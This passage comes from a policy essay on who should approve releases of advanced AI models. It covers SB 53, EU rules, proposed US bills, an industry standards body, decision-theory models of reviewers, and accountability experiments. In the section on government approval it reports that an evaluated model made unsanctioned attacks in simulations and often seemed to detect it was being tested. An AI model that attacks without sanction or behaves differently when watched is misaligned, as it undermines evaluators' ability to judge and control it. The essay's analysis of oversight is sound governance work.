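*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends the general approach. It argues that lawmakers face a dilemma, because early rules may lock in bad policy while late ones leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and government bodies check their claims.

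Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute supports this criticism, since it protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false statements but gives no official a right to test a model or inspect the evidence behind a summary.

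The Carnegie report acknowledges that California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents. The state must also decide how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the rules should cover. Its choices will matter elsewhere because SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

The table shows who receives the company's reasons under each set of rules and who can act on them.

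| Rules | What the company writes | Who receives it | Who may refuse before release | Who may act afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Annex IV file | Regulators, on request | Only the company | Regulators can order withdrawal |
| EU, biometric systems that need outside assessment (from December 2027) | Annex IV file | Notified body | Notified body, in some cases for the Commission | Regulators can order withdrawal |
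| EU, general-purpose models under the Code | Framework and model report | AI Office | Only the company | Commission can order a recall |
| California, SB 53 | Framework, transparency report, summaries on internal use | The public; the state for internal use | Only the company | Attorney General can seek fines |

### Should the developer decide?

Almost everywhere, the developer has the right to decide whether to release the most powerful models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, objected to this even though OpenAI had just used that right cautiously by cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson argued that a company with every reason to behave recklessly will not always choose well.

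The best argument for letting the developer decide whether to release a model is that its staff know how they trained it, can test it without its safeguards and have watched it work for months. They can also start fixing a flaw within a day of finding it, while an outside body might still be negotiating access. Delaying a release can also be unsafe, because the new version may correct faults in the one that customers already use.

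These are good reasons for the developer to do much of the testing, but weaker reasons for letting it decide whether to release. Whether strangers should bear a risk is not a technical question, and the company profits if the answer is yes. Jackson notes that when OpenAI held back its model, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Anthropic cited the same kind of competition when it gave up its commitment to stop even if its competitors didn't. If Anthropic is right, developers need someone who can make them all stop at once.

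### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for testing the most advanced models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) compares the plan to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. CNN reported that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release.

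Such a body could pay enough to attract people who understand the models, and it could revise its tests much faster than a legislature can revise a law. If every leading company had to pass the same tests, none would lose customers by being the only one to delay a release.

American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join the stockbrokers' regulator, which a government agency supervises. If a similar body for AI lacked such backing, a company that failed a test could release the model anyway or leave the body. AI companies would also supply much of the body's money and expertise, so it might go easy on them.

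Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that third-party assessments have repeatedly shown their limits in finance and aviation. Bogen said that outside testers can find faults, but that changing what companies do also takes other tools, such as an obligation to fix the faults.

Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals have the skill and a motive to look hard for problems. They also have a motive to exaggerate what they find, or to be lenient in the hope of getting the same treatment.

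### Government approval

A government can bind every company that operates in its territory, including those that would never join a voluntary body. At least in a democracy, it also answers to the people who would suffer from a false approval.

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals along these lines, none of which is law. According to the news site Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

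- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI backed it in September 2026, when it would have made developers embed outside evaluators in their work, according to Rubio-Licht.
- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

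Britain has moved more slowly. After the 2024 election, the UK government promised binding requirements for the few companies that build the most powerful AI systems, but two years later there was still no such law. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026).

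Britain's AI Security Institute is evidence that officials can know enough to evaluate AI models, which critics of government approval doubt. According to Jackson, the institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The result is hard to interpret because the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Still, the institute clearly had the skill to test for such behavior, though it had no power to stop the release.

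The worry about delay has better support. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses by 16 months because its standards and authorities weren't ready. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to begin, long enough for companies to release several generations of models.

Governments also risk capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53, one has joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. These moves suggest that regulators and companies recruit from the same small group of experts, though they are no sign of wrongdoing.

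A government may also not be worried about AI. Rubio-Licht writes that the Trump administration has made clear it doesn't believe AI presents the kind of risks the industry warns about. An approval office under such a government could have the power to stop a release and never use it, which would make it a passive control.

The doubts about expertise and delay mostly concern who does the testing. A government can keep the power to refuse a release and give the testing to specialists, as the Commission does when it assigns an assessment to a notified body. Evaluators working inside a company could also learn, well before launch, much of what its staff know. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving them "employee-like access". Dividing the work this way seems better than leaving both jobs to the developer or an industry body.

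If the regulator has not answered by launch day, a rule like the MONITOR Act's keeps the model off the market, so a slow agency will hold back some safe models. If the government only has the option to block, the developer can release the model, and a slow agency will let some dangerous ones through. Waiting is probably the less harmful mistake for a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, but probably not for a routine update to an ordinary chatbot. It would therefore make sense to require approval only above a capability threshold.

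## What theory says about when a gate is worth having

A review gate takes reviewers' time and delays both safe and unsafe systems, so it is worth having only if it improves enough decisions to make up for that. Economists and engineers have simple models for working this out. Most of the numbers below are invented and are not estimates for real AI systems, but they show which facts matter most and how easily a gate can become useless.

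### When a review can change the decision

The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by choosing with it than without it. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, gives the example of an investor who consults a perfect forecaster. If the forecaster predicts a rising market, the investor buys the risky stock they would have bought anyway and gains nothing from the forecast. If the forecaster predicts a flat or falling market, the investor chooses a savings account instead, and all of the forecast's value comes from this change of choice.

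Suppose a company has 1,000 AI systems waiting for release, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe, but it doesn't know which are which. Each safe release earns $1 million and each unsafe one costs $20 million. Releasing everything would earn $900 million and cost $2 billion, for a net loss of $1.1 billion, or $1.1 million per system. Without a review, the company would do better to release nothing and get zero. A reviewer who approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones lets through 810 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones. Those releases earn $810 million and cost $400 million, for a net gain of $410 million, or $410,000 for each of the original 1,000 systems.

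The reviewer refuses the other 170 systems, of which 90 are safe and 80 are unsafe. Releasing them anyway would yield 90 − 1,600 = −1,510, so the company should accept the refusals. If an unsafe release lost the company only 1 instead of 20, releasing them would yield 90 − 80 = 10. The company would then do best to release even the refused systems, so the reviewer would be worth nothing despite being just as accurate.

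A gate is passive if the company would do the same thing whatever the reviewers found. If every system gets approval, the result is −1.1 per system, the same as with no gate, and the company also has to pay the reviewers.

A gate can also be partly passive. Suppose leadership overrules a random share *p* of the refusals. The value per system is then 0.41 − 1.51*p*, which reaches zero when *p* is about 27%. Above that, the company would be better off releasing nothing. Leaders who overrule only the mistaken refusals would do better, but they would need to know something the reviewer didn't.

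The same logic applies to checks on a system already in use. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a company that monitors an AI agent and can repair it. If the company has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluating the agent has no value, no matter how many samples it tests. They conclude that a company cannot judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget.

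One way to spot a passive gate is to ask the person with the decision right, before the review, which result would lead to a refusal. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, recommends stating in advance which outcomes would trigger actions such as shipping or not shipping. A test can be useful even if nothing it finds would block a release, because it can change what the developers do next. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a debugging test that helps developers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent.

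### How many reviewers should have to agree

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz studied how organizations combine the judgments of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, with polyarchies, where one approval is enough.

The table shows both approval rules for the invented company, assuming reviewers err independently. If both reviewers must agree, they approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of safe systems and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of unsafe ones. If either can approve, a system is rejected only when both refuse it, so they approve 1 − 0.1² = 99% of safe systems and 1 − 0.8² = 36% of unsafe ones.

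| Who must approve | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Value per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (release everything) | 100% | 100% | 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 |
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 0.81 − 0.4 = 0.41 |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 0.729 − 0.08 = 0.649 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 0.891 − 0.72 = 0.171 |
| All of three | 72.9% | 0.8% | 0.656 − 0.016 = 0.640 |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 0.875 − 0.208 = 0.667 |

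For every 1,000 systems, a second required reviewer blocks 16 more unsafe ones, which saves 320, but wrongly refuses 81 more safe ones, for a net gain of 239. A third required reviewer blocks only about 3 more unsafe systems, which saves 64, and wrongly refuses 73 more safe ones, leaving the company slightly worse off. *Dynamic screening* (2022) also finds, in a different model, that one more referee or stage can make screening worse, although adding many would probably improve it. The company could make better use of the third reviewer by requiring approval from any two of the three.

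Reviews also cost money. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh the benefit of more evaluation against its cost. Suppose the company's second reviewer sees only the 830 systems that the first approved. The gain of 239 then exceeds the cost of the second reviewer if each review costs less than about 0.29 (239 divided by 830).

The best approval rule depends heavily on the loss from a false approval. Requiring both reviewers to approve beats accepting either one's approval only if that loss is more than about 5. If the loss is 2, accepting either approval yields 0.819 and requiring both yields 0.721. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves more generally that, for a fixed committee, a greater loss from false approvals never makes a more lenient rule optimal.

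### Reviewers who copy each other or share blind spots

The gain from a second reviewer depends on that reviewer making a separate judgment. Suppose both must approve, but the second copies the first 80% of the time. The company then has, in effect, one reviewer 80% of the time and two the rest, so the value is 0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 0.649 = 0.458. The second reviewer adds about 0.048 instead of 0.239, a loss of four-fifths of the benefit, even though every approved system still has two signatures.

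Reviewers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, for instance because they had the same training. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) separates each reviewer's lasting bias from the random variation between their judgments. Averaging removes the random part but leaves whatever bias the reviewers share. If *k* reviewers have biases with correlation *ρ*, they reduce bias only as well as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent reviewers would. Twelve reviewers with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent reviewers. Their average score still varies much less than one reviewer's, so the panel looks more reliable while being almost as biased as a single reviewer.

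Safety engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a safety system that needs at least two of its three identical components to work. Shared causes account for only a tenth of each component's failures, but for about 87% of the chance that the system will fail when needed.

Using AI models as extra reviewers doesn't avoid this. Li and Hai estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of models from different families, and close to 1 between repeated answers from the same model, so asking one model three times is nearly the same as asking it once.

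Companies may struggle to tell from their files whether reviewers agree because of copying or because of shared errors. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) describes a case with two reviewers in which the public record looks the same either way. Hiding the first opinion from the second reviewer stops the copying, but does nothing about a blind spot that both already had. To address a shared blind spot, the company needs reviewers with different training or different evidence.

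*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that advice from an AI system can make the final decision worse, because the person who receives it does less checking. A persuasive design justification could plausibly have the same effect on reviewers. For example, if the online shop's fraud analyst had trusted the arithmetic in the refund record, they might never have questioned the assumptions behind it. It would probably help if reviewers noted what they want to test before reading the team's conclusions.

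### How quickly a record goes out of date

Even a good approval loses value as the system changes. Suppose material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per month, and the company corrects the record only at a review every *T* months. The chance that no change has happened *t* months after a review is e^(−*rt*). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time that the record is current, and the rest is the share of time that it is outdated:

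1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

This formula comes from Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, which examines how often a search engine should revisit web pages to keep its copies current. With one material change every two months (*r* = 0.5), a company that reviews once a year has an outdated record about 83% of the time. Quarterly review reduces this to 48% and monthly review to 21%. To get below 10%, the company would need to review roughly every 13 days.

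Reviews also need to be evenly spaced. If the company holds four a year on average but at random times, the figure rises from 48% to 60%, according to another of Cho and Garcia-Molina's formulas. When two reviews fall close together, the second finds little new, and the harm from the long gap afterwards outweighs the benefit of the short one.

Constant review would be wasteful in Zhang and Esposito's model. The best interval between evaluations is approximately √(2*c*/*κq*), where *c* is the cost of an evaluation, *q* is how fast the agent's reliability drifts and *κ* is how costly it is to be unsure of that reliability. The approximation holds when each evaluation is fairly accurate. Because of the square root, a company whose system starts drifting four times as fast should evaluate it only twice as often.

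The alternative is to review whenever something changes. If staff notice every material change and act at once, the record is never outdated for long and nobody wastes time on reviews that find nothing. But people miss changes, and a missed change leaves the record wrong until somebody notices a later one. In the best case, each change that staff notice leads to an immediate review of the whole record, which also catches any changes they missed earlier. Even then, if they notice only half of all changes, a company that relies on these reviews alone has an outdated record half the time.

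The table shows how much a company gains by combining dates and triggers, again with one material change every two months.

| Scheduled review | Outdated, dates only | Outdated, if staff also notice and act on half of changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Eventually always | 50% |
| Yearly | 83% | 42% |
| Quarterly | 48% | 24% |
| Monthly | 21% | 11% |

These figures get worse if a triggered review covers only the change that prompted it. With quarterly review dates, the record would then be outdated about 30% of the time instead of 24%. Without any scheduled reviews, it would stay outdated from the first unnoticed change onward.

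Assuming that half of all changes are noticed may be optimistic. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, measured the automatic notices that websites send to search engines when a page changes. In one set of pages, notices accompanied fewer than half of the real changes, and more than four in five notices were false alarms. Web pages differ from AI systems, but the causes of these errors probably apply to both. The search engine and the website can disagree about what counts as a change, just as an engineer may regard a new model as routine maintenance while a fraud analyst would want to test it.

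The assumption that changes happen at random is also crude. A company plans many of its changes, such as a higher refund limit, and can hold the review before making them. The formula fits unplanned changes better, such as a supplier updating a model without notice or customers finding a new trick. Zhang and Esposito found that the reliability of a real AI job interviewer moved noticeably even between recorded updates. When a record becomes outdated, one of the reasons for thinking the system safe no longer holds, but the system may still be safe.

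### What the gate does to the teams, and what the company doesn't know

The invented company knows how often its reviewers are wrong, but a real company usually learns of a false approval only after some harm, and almost never learns of a false refusal. If a single reviewer in fact approves more than about 40% of unsafe systems, rather than 20%, the invented company is worse off than if it released nothing. A real company could estimate its rate of false approvals by slipping systems with known faults into the queue, but that would only cover the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.

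Safety in real systems is also a matter of degree. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) restates Sah and Stiglitz's theory with a curve in which the chance of approval rises with a project's quality. Requiring unanimity shifts the curve, so a project has to be better to have the same chance of approval. Some of the benefit of a second signature therefore comes from a higher standard, which one strict reviewer could also apply.

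The arithmetic also assumes that the gate doesn't affect what teams submit. That is almost certainly false, and the effect could go either way. If teams fix more faults beforehand because they expect hard questions, the share of unsafe systems might fall from 10% to 5%. One reviewer would then yield 0.655 per system, slightly more than two reviewers yielded at 10%. If teams become careless because they expect the reviewer to catch everything, the share might rise to 20%, and the value with one reviewer would fall to −0.08. A gate that never refuses anything may therefore have persuaded teams to hold back their unsafe systems, or it may be approving everything without scrutiny, and the refusal count alone isn't enough to tell which.

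Teams may also learn to pass the review without making a safer system. *Certified Safe* (2024), which on balance favors government approval for the most advanced AI, warns that a company might fraudulently report test results or deploy a different model from the one regulators approved. Even an honest company may report selectively. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator that relies on firms for evidence because evidence is costly to produce, and the firms can choose what to report.

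### The case against gates

The table already counts false refusals (requiring both reviewers blocks 19% of the company's safe systems), but it leaves out delay. Suppose the second review takes a month. If the company replaces each system after a year, it loses a twelfth of the value of every safe release, and the yield with two reviewers drops from 0.649 to 0.588, still far above the 0.41 from one reviewer. If it replaces each system after three months, it loses a third of the value, and the yield drops to 0.406, just below that of one reviewer. The same review therefore becomes harder to justify as companies release new models faster.

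Reviewers may also refuse too much to protect themselves. In Malladi's model, a regulator that expects others to judge its decisions in hindsight limits or delays approvals even when waiting would bring no new information. This is a worry for government agencies, which get blamed for disasters but seldom for delaying useful products. In an AI company whose leadership picks the reviewers, the pressure is probably to approve too much.

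The strongest objection to gates is that some faults appear only in use. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities whose side effects become clearer only after they begin, when undoing them is costly. In *Regulation with experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) model a product that is tested before its introduction and can be withdrawn if enough bad news emerges afterwards. They conclude that regulators who require approval should be lenient about granting it.

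A small trial can raise the yield more than a second reviewer. Suppose the invented company has one reviewer and then releases each approved system to 5% of its users. Unsafe systems do 5% of their usual harm during the trial, and the company withdraws 80% of them before full release. Of 1,000 systems, 20 unsafe ones enter the trial and do 1 unit of harm each, and the 4 that the company misses do another 19 units each. The total yield is 810 − 20 − 76 = 714, or 0.714 per system, compared with 0.649 for two reviewers.

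The trial helps only if the harm grows with the number of users and the company can stop it. If one early user could cause the whole disaster, or if the company has published the model's weights, the trial itself leads to the full harm of 20 for each unsafe system. The yield then falls back to 0.41, the same as without a trial.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend the idea of a trial into a rule for regulators. They distinguish learning by using a technology more widely, which risks irreversible harm, from learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast a company may scale up and tightens or loosens as evidence arrives. In their model, this limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning or how much it cares about harm to others.

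A speed limit of this kind is in effect a series of small gates instead of one large one, so it also depends on someone acting on bad news. The regulator must be able to measure how widely a company is using its technology and enforce the cap, which is an assumption of the theoretical model. For most products, a light review followed by slow growth looks better than a long review followed by release to everyone, but not for an AI model that could do catastrophic harm as soon as its first user has access.

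## What experiments show about justifying and reviewing decisions

People may decide differently when they expect to have to explain their decisions, an expectation psychologists call accountability. A reviewer's error rate may therefore vary, although calculations about review gates treat it as fixed. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a 2019 review of 266 experiments, reports that accountability has many good effects on how individuals decide. In some experiments, though, it makes people's reasoning worse, and whether it does depends largely on timing.

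### Reasons written before and after a commitment

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions afterwards to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half of the people wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their opinion on a scale, while the other half marked the scale first.

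Coders then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who said only that capital punishment was barbaric scored 1. Someone who thought that some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. The table gives the average scores.

| Whom people expected to answer to | Thoughts written first | Opinion marked first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
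| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to answer to someone whose views they didn't know raised the complexity of what people wrote by 0.49 points if they wrote before marking an opinion, and lowered it by 0.25 points if they marked an opinion first. The published test statistics imply effects of about 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations, which are large for a psychology experiment. People who had already committed to an opinion mostly looked for reasons why they were right. The order made no significant difference to people who answered to nobody, so commitment alone did not have this effect.

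In a company, a team that writes a design justification nearly always expects to answer to somebody. Brandes objected to late records because a reader cannot tell them apart from rationalisations. The experiment suggests that a late record will probably also leave out considerations that an early one would have included. A company could therefore ask for the alternatives and assumptions while the team is still undecided, and let the team add the final choice and the test results later.

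However, the experiment could not show whether more complex reasoning led to better decisions, because the four issues had no right answers. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only about 2 out of 7 for complexity.

People who knew their audience's views also moved towards those views, provided they wrote first. On a seven-point scale where higher means more liberal, opinions averaged 5.49 among people expecting a liberal audience, 4.37 among those expecting a conservative one, and 4.80 among those who answered to nobody. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and move back once the audience has gone.

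Advisers who know what the decision-maker hopes to hear may feel pressure to recommend it, and this could happen at any review gate. At OpenAI, for example, leadership appoints the safety advisers and can renew their terms. Leadership could reduce the pressure by not revealing its preference until the advisers have written their recommendation.

Having to answer to a tough audience can also make decisions worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A strict review late in a project might likewise push a frightened team to defend a design it should abandon.

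*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Accountability helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgment, and should have a legitimate reason to ask. An outside reviewer who joins early can meet most of these conditions, unlike a chief executive who has already announced the launch date.

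### Answering for the process or for the result

A company can judge its reviewers by how carefully they reviewed or by whether the systems they approved turned out to be safe. Many psychologists have preferred to judge people on the process, because results depend partly on luck and the pressure to deliver them can make people anxious.

In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared holding people accountable for their decision process with holding them accountable for the outcome, using judgments about other people's attitudes. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that having to justify judgments improved calibration, meaning that people's confidence better matched how often they were right. But people who answered for their process also used irrelevant information more often. *The Effect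 of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a review that pooled such experiments, excluded the 1996 study because it lacked the averages and spreads needed to calculate an effect size.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test. For ten months, 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. There were 137 questions, and people could update their forecasts until each question closed. The researchers randomly assigned people to be held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, for the process they used to make them, or for both equally.

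Half of the process score came from behavior that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written reasons were. The researchers did not reveal exactly which behavior they counted, so people could not easily pad their scores the way they can pad a company's documentation checklist.

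Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. They averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.277, the group held accountable for both accuracy and process scored 0.297, and the group held accountable for process alone scored 0.330. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a 63% chance would score 0.277, and one who gave it a 59% chance would score 0.330. The gap between the accuracy and process groups was 0.23 standard deviations and grew over the ten months. Among individual forecasters, the overall gap was smaller and barely statistically significant.

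Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters held accountable for accuracy with a group that had no accountability, feedback or training. The second group did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 (lower is better), a gap of 0.49 standard deviations. The lack of training probably does not explain the gap, because training made no significant difference in another comparison. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the second group, so other differences between the groups might explain it.

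Holding forecasters accountable for accuracy probably worked well because they learned how accurate they had been about three times a month. The online shop could similarly count its refund assistant's wrong refunds every week and judge the head of payments partly on the total. A company that releases a model that might help someone build a weapon may get no informative result for years, and the first may be a disaster. It has to judge most of its reviewers' work by the process they followed, even though forecasters held accountable only for process were less accurate.

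For ordinary systems, judging people on both their accuracy and their reasoning seems sensible. The group judged on both was nearly as accurate as the group judged on accuracy alone, and other people learned more from its written reasons.

Whether people perform better when held accountable for results or for process may also depend on the task. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* pooled nine experiments and found no overall difference between the two. People performed 0.48 standard deviations better on complex tasks when they were accountable for results, and 0.96 better on simple tasks when they were accountable for process. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) likewise found that the advantage of process accountability did not extend to more complex tasks.

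The pooled figures are uncertain. Results still varied widely within each type of task, only three experiments were classed as simple, and the review's table lists identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a copying error. But the pattern is plausible. Checking that a team ran every required test is fairly simple, and a company could judge that check by the process followed. Deciding whether the test results justify a release is much harder to reduce to a procedure.

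Having to give reasons sometimes makes no difference to accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues taught 144 people to estimate how poisonous invented bugs were from features such as leg length and spots. In 20 of the 250 practice rounds, some of them had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. When everyone later judged new bugs, the explainers' typical error was 6.2 on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.5 for people who had explained nothing, and the data favored no real difference between the groups. A second experiment, with 110 people and an easier rule to learn, had a similar result. People were less confident on the rounds they had to explain, but no more accurate. Perhaps reflection added little because they saw the right answer after every practice round.

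### Do professionals respond in the same way?

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, citing the 2019 review, reports that 83% of accountability experiments took place in laboratories and 73% used students. Effects tend to be larger in students than in professionals, so the large effects on political opinions may overstate how much accountability would affect a company's engineers.

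The regulatory study used a more realistic task. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt organisation whose chief executive might have mismanaged it, then judged how likely mismanagement was and explained their judgment from memory. In the first two samples, 86 students and 77 professional regulators, the researchers told some participants in the instructions that others would assess their judgment. This had no effect, and participants had often missed or disregarded the notice.

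The researchers therefore told some members of a third sample, 85 judges and legal professionals, to expect to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors. These people remembered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes than the rest, each by roughly half a standard deviation, but they were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other. A line in a policy saying that the board may review a decision could be as easy to miss as the notice in the instructions, so scheduling a meeting with the board would probably have more effect.

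The order of the evidence also affected judgments in the first two samples. People who read the nine incriminating pieces last judged the chief executive more harshly than people who read them earlier, and the professionals were at least as susceptible as the students, possibly more so. A team that ends its launch file with the good news may therefore gain an advantage without writing anything false. Experience did improve accuracy, since the students made twice as many mistakes as the regulators.

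The benefits of accountability vary by profession. INFORMS's *ACCOUNTABILITY KEEPS DECISIONS MORE HONEST –SOMETIMES– SAYS STUDY OF TWO PROFESSIONS* (2000) reports an experiment in which auditors and salespeople both distorted new information to favor whichever option was already ahead. Accountability reduced the distortion only among the salespeople, and only to a limited extent. Perhaps auditors already work as though someone will check them. If so, an extra reviewer would not make them much more careful. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment on managers' predictions, tested how accountability affected the weight managers gave to research versus their own judgment. The effect differed between departments.

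None of the participants in these experiments were deciding whether to release a real product. They had no launch date, sales target or boss waiting for an answer, and most of the experiments lasted a single session. A company that reviews hundreds of small updates a year could run a better test by randomly choosing half of them, asking those teams to write down alternatives and assumptions before settling on a design, and comparing how many faults turned up later in each half. It could not test catastrophic risks this way, but it would learn whether early justifications improve its ordinary decisions.

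### Recorded reasons in software design

A written justification may help a later reader even if it doesn't help the person who wrote it. Nogueira and colleagues tested how easily students could write such justifications. In *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006) tested whether the justifications help someone who has to revisit the decision.

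The participants were fifty master's students in Rome, who took over an invented project to build hospital software. The requirements had changed and the original designers had left. Each student handled two old decisions, one with its reasons recorded and one with only the result. The researchers varied which decision came with reasons from team to team, so that one decision being easier than the other could not explain the outcome. The students worked both individually and in teams of five.

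The records included one score for how important each goal was to the decision and another for how well each alternative met that goal. Separating the two makes it easier to see what a change affects. In the shop's refund record, for instance, a new priority on preventing fraud would change that goal's importance score, while a better model would change the score for how well the 200-dollar limit met it.

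In an experiment by Falessi and colleagues, students made significantly better decisions when they had the recorded reasons for a design, both individually and in teams, and they took no longer to decide. This is some of the most direct evidence that design justifications are useful when a system changes. Falessi and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which recorded reasons helped people predict the effects of a change, although only some of the improvements were statistically significant.

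But the researchers gave the students the records, so the finding that decisions took no longer leaves out the main burden, which is writing them. Falessi and colleagues regard the effort of writing and updating records as their only disadvantage. It is a serious one, because the person who does the work may have left by the time anyone benefits. In *Design Decision Rationale*, Falessi, Cantone and Becker list this effort among the reasons teams rarely record why they made a decision. A company could limit this work by recording only decisions that would have serious consequences if wrong and that somebody is likely to reopen.

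### Reviewers who almost never see a bad case

In these experiments, people knew that every case needed thought. A reviewer at a well-run company may correctly approve fifty systems in a row before seeing a dangerous one. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After many images without a target, a searcher may well stop looking sooner or want stronger evidence before reporting one.

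Approving some borderline systems is reasonable when unsafe systems are rare, because a borderline result is then more likely to be a false alarm, and refusing every borderline system would stop many safe ones. It becomes a mistake when a missed danger does far more harm than a needless delay.

The value of review at the invented company with 1,000 systems depends heavily on how rare unsafe systems are. If only 10 are unsafe, and releasing each of those still costs $20 million, releasing everything earns 990 − 200 = $790 million. A reviewer who approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones raises this to 891 − 40 = $851 million. If the reviewer has become less alert and approves half of the unsafe systems, the total is 891 − 100 = $791 million, only $1 million more than releasing everything. A less alert reviewer might also refuse fewer safe systems, which would offset some of the loss.

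The effect probably applies most to people who make many quick checks, such as staff who approve an AI agent's permission requests all day. It should be weaker for a committee that spends weeks on one model, because the members work through many kinds of evidence, though a long run of successful launches could still lead them to expect another. A company might plant systems with known faults in the queue to measure false approvals, and this would also make bad cases less rare for the reviewers.

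### AI-written reasons and AI reviewers

A language model can write a design justification in seconds, which removes much of the work that keeps teams from recording their reasons but may also remove some of the benefit. In the experiment on political opinions, accountability helped people who were still working out what they thought. A team that uses a model to justify a finished design skips that stage. A later reader could still benefit, as the students in Rome did, but only if the record contains the team's real reasons, and a justification generated from the finished code alone is only a guess at those reasons.

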